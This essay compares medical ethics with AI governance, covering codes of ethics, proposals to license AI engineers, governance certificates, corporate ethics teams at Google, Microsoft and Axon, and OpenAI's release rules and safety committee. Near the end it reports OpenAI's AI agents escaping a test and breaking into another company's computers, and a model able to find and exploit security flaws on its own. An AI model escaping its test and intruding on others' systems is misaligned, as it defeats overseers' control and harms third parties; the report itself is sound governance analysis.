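Hospital policies and past cases help doctors apply their principles by turning "respect the patient's wishes" into rules about who must agree to what. But an AI developer who reads that a system should be "fair" has to decide alone what that means. Two developers can sign the same statement of principles without noticing that one thinks a fair hiring tool accepts men and women at the same rate, while the other thinks it has the same error rate for both.

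A doctor who breaks the profession's rules can lose her license and livelihood, but a member expelled from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) can keep working in the field.

Mittelstadt doubted that time alone would remove these differences between medicine and AI development. Large teams build AI systems, and often no single member understands the whole system. Developers may never meet the people a system harms, so they may not learn of the harm as soon as a surgeon usually learns that an operation went wrong.

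His comparison is with doctors, though. Bioethicists have no license to lose either, but their principles changed how researchers treat people because officials wrote those principles into federal rules.

### Codes, committees and laws

The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the analogy with medicine is close, although she grants that digital technology is more political and that private companies dominate it. In *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics*, she proposes that every technology company have an ethics committee with at least a technologist, an ethicist, a lawyer, an expert on risk and a member of the public. The committee could block grossly unethical projects and would advise on the rest. Members would keep their jobs whatever they recommended, and publicly funded committees would oversee the company ones and take the hardest cases.

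This committee would have more power than most hospital ethics committees, which can only advise. But a company that guaranteed the committee members' jobs could later withdraw the guarantee, so a law or an outside funder would probably have to back it.

Véliz also argues that a code can have "teeth" without being law, and gives the example of a doctor who loses his license for having a sexual relationship with a patient. The example arguably shows the opposite, since the state requires doctors to have a license. She does add that computer scientists and engineers should need licenses too.

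Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the success of bioethics mainly to legislation. They cite a review that classed 98% of 200 AI guidelines as non-binding "soft law". Even among government documents, only 18.7% proposed binding rules. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the first step may be to regulate developers as a profession, because otherwise there is nobody to impose the standards on.

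The history of bioethics supports them on legislation but not on the first step. The US rules on human subjects bind universities and the British embryo law binds anyone who handles an embryo, and neither country had to create a new profession first. Lawmakers have mostly taken the same approach to AI. In *A view from DC* (December 2026), Zweifel-Keegan observed that California's law on frontier models, similar laws in New York and Illinois, and the strictest European rules for general-purpose AI all focus on the model rather than on the people who build it.

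A profession can also punish its members informally. The political philosopher Rob Reich recalled in a Stanford HAI interview (*Rob Reich*, 2022) that biologists had agreed not to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos. When one researcher did it anyway, journals and conferences shut him out, and the Chinese government later imprisoned him. Reich said that almost nobody could name an AI scientist who had become an outcast because of his model.

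Even if AI developers agreed on whom to shun, shunning would probably work less well on them than on academic biologists, who need journals, grants and invitations. An engineer at a frontier lab mainly needs the support of an employer, who may be pleased with a model that the engineer's colleagues elsewhere deplore.

### Whether reading a code changes decisions

The ACM has had a code of ethics since 1972 and updated it in 2018 for the first time in 26 years. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affected what developers said they would do.

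Researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, most of them drawn from dilemmas that programmers had described online.

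The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. By the paper's counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

News stories may have influenced the students more than the code of ethics did. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterward, and none of them would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may already be more careful, so the story might not have changed their minds.

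This is decent evidence that giving developers a code of ethics achieves little, but it can't rule out a modest effect. With only about fifty professionals in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten or fifteen percentage points. The comparison group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, and no participant could lose a job or a license over an answer.

Studies in other fields have had mixed results. A meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites found that merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behavior, but codes that organizations enforced and built into their culture did. In 2022 Corrêa and colleagues still relied on the ACM experiment and older studies of other occupations. No one seems to have run a comparable test on people who build AI models, let alone one with real penalties.

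There is little reason to expect much from an oath alone, such as the "Hinton Oath" that TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* proposes for AI engineers. McNamara and colleagues note that Volkswagen's engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities. An oath might have encouraged them to do so, but a regulator they trusted and protection from dismissal would probably have helped more.

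### Certificates for AI governance staff

Some AI credentials already exist. The best known is the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, now known as the IAPP, which announced the exam in March 2024 (IAPP, 2024). The certificate is for people who oversee how organizations build, buy and use AI, many of whom come from law, privacy or compliance.

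Candidates for the AIGP certificate need no experience or particular degree, according to *What Is AIGP*, a guide from the training company Training Camp. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study for the exam, which has 100 multiple-choice questions on the principles of AI governance, the relevant laws and standards, and how to oversee AI while a company develops and uses it. One sample question asks for the main purpose of an AI impact assessment, and the wrong answers include working out the return on investment. To keep the certificate, holders must earn continuing education credits and either pay a fee or join the IAPP.

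Tech Jack Solutions' *IAPP AIGP Certification*, a career guide that promotes the certificate, gives the exam fee as $799 and the number of holders as about 4,000 worldwide. The holder count is rough at best, but if it is close, the AIGP overtook the hospital ethicists' HEC-C in number of holders within about two years, no doubt partly because the HEC-C requires 400 hours of practice.

ISACA, an association for auditors and security staff, has a more demanding certificate in AI security management. InfosecTrain's *ISACA AAISM vs. IAPP AIGP* explains that holders must also maintain one of two established security certificates, which take years of work to earn. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that in October 2026 ISACA was also adding a credential in AI governance.

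In September 2026, more than two years after people began taking its exam, the IAPP was still working out whom it was certifying. Casovan, who runs the association's AI center, asked in *AI Governance Skills Framework* who AI governance professionals are, what they do and what they should know.

The certificates can be useful. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is better off if someone on its staff knows what the law requires and what to ask the seller. But a safety researcher at a frontier lab who opposes a model's launch would get little from the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate. Multiple-choice questions about governance can't show whether she knows how to test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons.

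### Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers

The law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2023) argued in the Lawfare article *Setting a Higher Bar* that companies could not be trusted to govern themselves, and proposed that only licensed engineers be allowed to build AI. These engineers would need an accredited education and would have to follow rules written by independent bodies of engineers. Professional tribunals could fine them, suspend them or revoke their licences, and people harmed by careless work could sue for malpractice.

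Sharma (2025) developed the idea in a law review article and applied it to the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out to diagnose Covid-19 patients and predict the spread of the disease. Studies found basic errors in the tools and found none of them ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some. She argues that the engineers would have thought twice before selling them if they could have lost a license. Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI* reports that a policy adviser mentioned the proposal at a US Senate subcommittee hearing.

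Sharma thinks a license would also protect engineers from their managers. A hospital can cut its budget, but not so far that its doctors would have to commit malpractice. A licensed AI engineer could likewise refuse to skip a required test, and a company that forced her to skip it would risk a lawsuit.

Licensing would give engineers power that bioethicists never had, because a lab needs engineers to train a model, while a hospital can treat patients without an ethics consultant. If every licensed engineer would lose her license for skipping a required test, a company would gain nothing by firing the first one who refused to skip it.

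The argument works only where the profession has a clear standard. If the rules require only that a model be "acceptably safe", a company can look for a licensed engineer who honestly believes that its model qualifies.

Another law professor, Bryan Choi, would delay the malpractice standard because AI practitioners have not agreed on what competent work requires. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) prefers strict liability for now, under which whoever is responsible for an AI system pays for the harm it does, however careful they were. A court can apply that rule without knowing what a competent engineer would have done. Choi would later apply the malpractice standard to questions that call for judgment and on which experts still disagree.

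Sharma answers that professions start with crude rules against the worst practices and improve them over time, so the lack of standards is a reason to start writing them. She is probably right about a Covid tool trained on patients' scans, since few experts would defend testing it on the same patients. A crude first rule is harder to identify for a model that might help someone make a weapon. Strict liability also has a weakness in that case, because the damage could exceed what any company can pay.

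### What a licensing law would have to settle

Any licensing law has to define what only license holders may do. Sharma would let the licensing body decide what counts as building AI, so that the definition could change with the technology. A broad definition would cover a student who adapts a free model over a weekend. Mittelstadt, who supports some licensing despite his doubts, suggests starting with riskier systems, such as facial recognition for the police. At a frontier lab, it might be simplest to require a license only for signing the statement that a model is safe enough to release. Few people would need a license, and everyone would know who had signed. To stop the company from asking engineers until one agrees to sign, the law could require that any second opinion come from an engineer the company did not choose.

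Sharma wants a body of AI engineers to decide who is competent, partly because she thinks industry too easily captures government. But many of the engineers who know the most capable models work for the companies that sell them, or hope to work there. Industry can also easily gain seats on such a body. IAPP (2026), for example, announced that OpenAI's head of privacy law had joined its board and that an executive of the software company Workday would chair it. Both may be excellent directors, and a voluntary certificate can survive some industry influence. A body that controlled who could build AI would need stronger protection, such as the British rule that keeps doctors and embryo researchers in the minority on the authority that licenses them.

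Under Sharma's plan, colleagues or members of the public could complain about an engineer to a tribunal with the power to strike the engineer off. The tribunal would need to see company records, which is one reason she wants engineers to document their decisions. Even with those records, it might struggle to find the right person to punish, because, as Mittelstadt points out, a fault in an AI system can rarely be traced to one team member. He also warns that professional ethics directs attention to individual wrongdoers and away from the companies and business models behind them. For example, a tribunal could strike off the engineer who approved a system, while the executive who set the deadline kept his job because he didn't need a licence.

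Tribunals could also punish critics. If the code required engineers to keep their employers' secrets, as most professional codes do, a researcher who took alarming test results to a journalist could lose her career, whereas today she risks her job. Sharma cites doctors who lost their licenses for spreading vaccine misinformation as an example of enforcement. Many people will approve of that, but AI has far more questions on which today's minority might turn out to be right. A licensing law should at least let engineers take safety concerns to a regulator without risking their licenses.

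Entry rules could be a less visible way to exclude critics. A degree requirement would keep out some people whom AI safety fellowships now accept without a doctorate or publications. If only building models required a license, outsiders could still criticize the models. Requiring a license to evaluate models would be more dangerous, because a company could dismiss an unwelcome finding from a sociologist or journalist as unlicensed work.

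### Disagreement about what practitioners should know

A licensing exam would need a common syllabus, which AI practitioners lack. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, divides AI ethics alone into three kinds of work, each with its own questions and expertise. *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics* (2022) suggests that the field rely less on moral principles and borrow from practical disciplines such as safety research and impact assessment. An exam based on this advice would cover quite different material from one on moral principles.

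Safety researchers would add other subjects. Some of the disagreement is about aims rather than knowledge. A specialist in discrimination may think worrying about future superintelligence distracts from the people algorithms are harming today. A safety researcher may reply that a perfectly fair model could still be too dangerous to build.

Doctors also disagree deeply about medicine, but they still share an exam in anatomy. AI practitioners could perhaps agree on a similar minimum, such as basic statistics, honest reporting of test results and the main ways tests mislead. Such an exam would keep out some incompetent people, but it would not settle whether to release a particular model.

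### When AI does the certified work

Suppose a credentialed researcher asks an AI model to design safety tests, run them and draft the report, which she then reads and signs. Her credential shows that she once knew how to do this work, but not whether she did it this time or could have spotted the model's mistakes.

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, describes this as a general problem for licensed professions. The law still requires a licensed doctor to prescribe and a licensed engineer to approve a bridge, but AI supplies more and more of the judgment behind these decisions. Licensing bodies developed when competent judgment was scarce and a polished report was fairly good evidence that a competent person had written it. AI can now produce a polished report for almost nothing, but checking it is still expensive.

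One of several adaptations Lovén suggests is a credential that covers one way of working with AI instead of a whole occupation, much as a pilot needs a separate rating for certain types of aircraft. A safety researcher might qualify to run a particular kind of test with a particular set of AI tools, and requalify when the tools changed. Requalifying would be a nuisance in a field where tools change every few months, but a five-year certificate would be worse because the methods it covered would become obsolete before it expired.

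Another option is to make the person who signs strictly liable for whatever the AI produced. This might work for a tax return, but it makes little sense for a frontier model, because no researcher could pay for the harm of a biological attack and sensible people would refuse to sign. The company would have to carry most of the liability.

Lovén's remaining suggestion is to certify the workflow by auditing how people and AI systems produce a judgment together. An auditor might plant errors in the AI's draft reports and count how many the researcher catches. This would test her competence better than multiple-choice questions, which an AI model could probably answer for her. It might also show that she catches very few errors because her manager gives her too little time to read the reports, such as an hour for four hundred pages.

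## Ethics teams and boards at technology companies, 2018 to 2024

Technology companies were hiring AI ethics staff for years before the IAPP offered a certificate for them. The teams and boards these companies set up were the first serious attempt to build an AI ethics workforce inside companies, and much of what they built is gone. Google closed its outside ethics council in 2019, most members of the ethics board at the police equipment maker Axon resigned in 2022, and Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in 2023.

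The companies were reacting to scandals. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had exploited the data of millions of Facebook users, and researchers had found racial bias in facial recognition. Some engineers were demanding the right to refuse projects they objected to. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at large companies who had taken on ethics work, most of them as part of their job. They call them "ethics owners" because, in corporate jargon, a project's owner is responsible for it across departments.

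Most of the ethics owners had a background in computer science, and only one had a humanities degree. They disagreed about whether ethics belonged with the lawyers, the researchers or the product designers. One had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for rejecting customers, much as federal officials turned the Belmont principles into rules for research. But no outside rule required companies to follow such guides. A senior research manager said that if an ethics process was a roadblock that added no value, people "literally won't do it, because they don't have to."

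Metcalf and colleagues argue that ethics owners also had to work within three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that talented engineers are the best judges of their own products, that social problems have technical solutions, and that the market rewards the best solutions. Ethics therefore tended to become a checklist or a piece of software, and a team could think its ethics work was finished once it had completed the steps.

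The study also notes that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. Like the bioethicists who said they had stopped unethical drug projects but could not give details, ethics owners may have prevented harms that outsiders never heard about.

### Influence instead of authority

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied what happened when ethics workers tried to change a product. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at companies with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Four others worked in machine learning without an ethics role. About half of the 25 were white, 60% were men, and all but one had a graduate degree.

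The researchers approached more than 150 people. Many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four who agreed to talk refused to be recorded. A sample this small can't show how common a problem was. It is also hard to tell which way the sample is biased, because people with grievances may be more willing to talk, but those with the worst experiences may have signed the strictest agreements.

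The main finding was that company policies, the daily work of product teams and the results for users had become disconnected from one another, which sociologists call "decoupling". A school principal, for example, might announce a new way of teaching but never check whether teachers use it.

Few of the ethics workers met open hostility, and engineers mostly said they were happy to help. But executives had generally not given the ethics workers the authority to require changes before a launch, or a budget to replace a biased dataset. The workers had to find sympathetic colleagues and persuade them, and a problem could go unfixed if the person running the product was not persuaded.

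Product managers controlled the time and the money, and executives expected them to launch on schedule. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when a serious objection would mean missing the deadline. One worker, whom the study calls Kate, avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and told engineers she was there to help them make a better product. This tactic makes sense when the fairer product is also the better one, but it leaves her with few arguments against a harmful product that works well.

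Others had to make a financial case for changes. James was an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its AI products alone than by slowing them down, and he never saw strong enough evidence. A research review board requires a scientist to show that her study's risks are reasonable, whereas at James's company critics had to prove harm, and without that proof the product stayed as it was.

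Personal influence also disappears when a company moves people around, as technology companies often do. James had three bosses in three months. As a side check, the researchers wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company.

A few interviewees said their companies had a stronger process, in which every project started with an impact assessment and a committee had to approve any use that the assessment marked as sensitive. Most of them liked this arrangement, which resembles a research review board except that the company could abolish it. Interviewees also agreed that regulation would make executives take ethics more seriously, especially if it came with fines, though some worried that the rules would suit some companies poorly.

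Where there was no such process, the person who raised a problem bore the risk. A worker called Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics program, left because he expected to find a serious fault just before a launch one day and have to become a whistleblower, with nothing to protect him. He thought ethics workers were often too junior to tell a team to cancel its product.

The risk was greater for people from marginalized groups. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, said that those most committed to the work had often faced discrimination themselves. They felt obliged to speak up more often, and some responses she got reminded her of racist internet forums. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru as proof of what could happen.

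### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru, a Black computer scientist, helped lead Google's Ethical AI team and was well known for her research on errors in facial recognition. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper about the ethics of large language models. Fortune (2020) reported that Google asked her to withdraw it. She and the company disagree about much of the rest, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email from each side.

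By Gebru's account, she told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. For two months the policy staff only asked for updates. Then, at a meeting called at short notice, a senior manager ordered her to retract the paper by the following week. She later learned that her manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she could not find out who had written them. She sent a detailed reply and received only the same order again.

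Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, told employees that reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper a day before its deadline, and that the authors had submitted it without waiting for comments. He said the reviewers then found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

Gebru gave her managers conditions for staying at Google. Dean said one condition was that Google name everyone consulted about the paper. He said she had offered to resign if Google refused, so Google accepted her resignation. But Gebru wrote, "I hadn't resigned," in a post that alphabetworkers reprinted in *Black Lives Apparently Don't Matter*. She said she had promised to respond after her vacation.

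Meanwhile, Gebru had emailed an internal group for women and their allies, urging them to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody held Google's leaders accountable. According to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, a manager cited that email as a reason to end her employment sooner than she had proposed. So even if she did offer to resign, Google decided to make her leave immediately.

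Google could reasonably want to review papers that carry its name. Academic journals also keep their reviewers anonymous, but a journal does not usually sell the product a paper criticizes, and an author whom one journal rejects can try another. Gebru could not stop Google from building language models, and its managers could block her from publishing her concerns about them. She lost her only position at the company she was trying to change, whereas Elizabeth Blackburn still had her university job after the White House removed her from the president's bioethics council.

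### Microsoft and the case for product teams

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules and principles, and the ethics and society team showed product designers how to apply them, partly through a role-playing game about the harm a product might do. One former employee said in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that people would otherwise read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies."

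In 2022 Microsoft's ethics team examined Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The team warned that anyone who typed in an artist's name could get images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. It suggested blocking the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace that would direct users to an artist's work. Employees said Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the team's concerns. On either account, the team had no power to delay the launch.

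That October, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. One employee asked him to reconsider. He refused, but said the team was "evolving", not going away. Most of the employees who were cut from the team moved to other jobs within Microsoft. On March 6, 2023, Microsoft told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team.

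Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, and Platformer counted three groups at the company still working on AI risks. Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles, in that office and in its product teams.

Montgomery wanted more of the ethics work to happen inside the product teams, and there is a good case for this. An ethicist on a product team can see a design before anyone has trained a model, which is when the workers in Ali's study most wanted to be involved. A central office of thirty people also can't examine everything a company of Microsoft's size makes.

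A director at a large technology company, whom Ali and colleagues call Siva, told them that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews, and that he had never needed to consult the fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed". Academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Siva's confidence is a good reason to have someone outside the product team check its work. An ethicist inside the team answers to the manager whose launch she might delay, and her promotion may depend on that launch. Many of Ali's interviewees admired how companies handle security and privacy, where enthusiasts within each team do much of the work but formal checks also apply. A company could copy this by putting ethicists in its product teams and requiring a separate office to approve the riskiest products.

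### Google's nine-day council

Unlike employees, outside advisers do not depend on the company for their careers. On March 26, 2019, Google announced an outside council to discuss difficult issues such as facial recognition. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) lists eight members, including a privacy economist, a philosopher, a retired diplomat and the head of a drone company. They were to meet four times that year. Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions but did not promise to follow their advice.

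The list also included Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Critics objected to her views on gay and transgender people, immigration and the environment. Four days after the announcement, the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti said he had declined to join, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* reported that nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove James. On April 4 Google closed the council, which had never met.

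Bryson (2019), a member of Google's AI ethics council, regretted its end in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*. She had expected the council to spend a whole day at its first meeting looking for weaknesses in Google's draft policy on facial recognition. Google had told members that it chose them partly because they would say exactly what they thought. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*, called a seat on the council "an unpaid, toothless position" and thought four meetings were far too few to understand Google's work.

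Both could be right. Eight well-chosen critics might greatly improve a draft policy in a day, but they could not have overseen Google. The employees who signed the petition had more leverage because Google needs its engineers, but they used it to change the council's membership rather than a product. A fight over abortion had likewise paralyzed the bioethics committee that Congress set up in the 1980s, though that committee lasted two years, longer than Google's council.

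### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon makes Tasers and is the main supplier of body cameras to American police. Its AI ethics board had 12 members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Axon had promised to consult them but had not promised to follow their advice.

The arrangement worked fairly well for about four years. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members credited the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool that collected social media data. They saw ideas while the company was still considering them, whereas Geron's board first met when the stem cell research was nearly finished. Axon's board members could also speak publicly about their concerns.

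Axon's ethics board spent more than a year on a proposal to put Tasers on police drones. In spring 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial, in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. Because the company was free to go ahead anyway, the members also worked out what safeguards a trial would need.

Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. It would station them in schools and other public places and use surveillance cameras and AI to detect attacks. The board had never considered this use. Its former chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed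 Drones* (2023).

Nine of the 12 members resigned on June 6, at least one of whom must have voted for the smaller trial. Axon paused the project the same day. Smith told the Associated Press that he had wanted to start a public conversation and that the slow police response in Uvalde had left him "catastrophically disappointed" (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). He also complained that the members had left before he could answer their technical questions. Friedman replied that any such drone was at least a couple of years away, so Axon had time to listen first.

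The resignations achieved in a day what the board's vote had not, but the members could not use that leverage again. That September Axon announced a new advisory council, led by one of its own executives, that would look at "a limited number of products per year". The Markup found that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website and that the new council had published none. In 2023 Axon said it still saw a future for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and it bought a company that makes drones for the military and police. It had not shipped any Taser drones by then.

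The board's success on facial recognition did not last either. The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras in December 2025 that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. About 50 officers wore the cameras, and staff checked the matches later at the station. Smith called the test early research and said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. That may be true, and a limited trial is a sensible way to find out. Friedman wanted Axon to publish its accuracy tests, but he was no longer on the board.

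Axon still employed a director of responsible AI, Ann-Li Cooke, who said the company wanted the watch list to cover only people with serious offenses. Edmonton's police also had to submit a privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner, which they did on the day they announced the test. The commissioner's office was still reviewing it after the cameras were in use.

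## Safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

Axon's ethics board voted against a small trial of Taser drones, and the chief executive announced a far more ambitious version anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic have at least written down who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so a researcher at OpenAI, for example, could find out before a launch who can overrule her.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

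Her finding, that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, matches a threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that might cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may develop such a model under tight security. Before release, it must add safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and watching for users who get around the refusals.

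The researcher doesn't decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Reports on the model go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. It is supposed to keep its suggestions as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision. He can reject the group's recommendation, and he doesn't have to wait for one, because the framework does not let the group "filibuster". Congress, by contrast, held back most funding for fetal research until its bioethics commission gave its advice.

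OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The company says this is meant to mix fresh views with experience, which is sensible, but a member who keeps recommending against launches could lose the seat at the end of the year without being dismissed.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies, urged OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the group. That would give the group something like a research review board's veto. OpenAI could answer that one named person should be responsible for weighing a model's risks against its benefits. A bigger problem with the proposal is that leadership would still choose the group's members, as Texas hospitals choose the members of their ethics committees.

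Like any employee, the researcher can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected violations through an internal procedure. So she could probably learn that the group had agreed with her and that the chief executive had overruled it, but after that only the board of directors could help her.

### The committee that can halt a model

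OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, describes the concessions. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release.

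OpenAI's directors therefore can't cite a duty to shareholders, as Michael West did when he explained why his ethics board at Advanced Cell Technology had no veto.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said that its requests for more information before a final review had held up a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back.

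Kolter's testimony is better evidence than most company ethics boards can offer, because he gave it in court and the committee answers to a body with a duty to put the mission first. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. If a delay meant only an extra week to rerun a test, the company could easily agree to it. Executives may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

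Not For Private Gain lists several reasons for doubt. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have full-time staff to oversee the company. In September 2026 Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had not yet named a second such director, which the agreements required it to do by late October. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, and each runs a business that is a prominent OpenAI customer. OpenAI also had not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions, so outsiders couldn't tell what needs the committee's approval.

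The committee also depends on the company for information. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company's computers. In late June, employees had linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The committee might have disagreed with that advice, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation afterward.

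An earlier board used a much greater power when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and that went badly for the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A committee that wanted to halt an important model would have to consider how many employees would support the decision.

### A second framework, and a model that reached the highest threshold

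In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier models and the European Union's code of practice. It doesn't change who decides on a release. For the details, it refers readers to the older framework's appendix on the advisory group, the chief executive and the board.

The rules for amending the new framework give some idea of who has influence. The Safety Advisory Group may propose changes, and so may the general counsel and other senior executives. The legal department runs the process. Important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring its approval.

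Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's new framework a watered-down version of the older one. The new framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, while the older one also covers models that only employees use. The new framework says OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, whereas the older one commits it to working with outside testers in certain cases. The new framework also omits the promise to stop developing a model that becomes too dangerous. These gaps matter because California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the new framework, while the older one is largely voluntary.

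The criticism is only partly fair. The new framework covers disasters with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the old one, and it adds the manipulation of public opinion as a risk. OpenAI (2026) also said the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Still, a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise little, and OpenAI put its most demanding commitment, to stop development, in the document that is harder to enforce.

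Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

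OpenAI had already paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources toward safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to Not For Private Gain, it restarted its largest training run on August 28, before it had updated the framework to set out safeguards for Critical models. The group complains that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have written down in advance.

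OpenAI regarded its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This was a reasonable partial defense, because nobody in 2023 could have specified every safeguard for a 2026 model. But OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and it did not. The executives who judged whether the improvised safeguards were adequate also wanted to resume training.

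The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also questioned whether OpenAI was following the rules that California can enforce. It said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over a model, but had not done so for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### Safety cases and a stop button

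That fall OpenAI began to move its checks to the period before a model is finished. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally these would be "safety cases", comprehensive evidence-based arguments about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the rules.

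Then in November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, and required a review before a model moves to the next stage. This improves on a single check before launch, which often comes too late to change much, as the ethics workers in Ali's study found. The Future of Life Institute had also asked OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before employees used a model widely.

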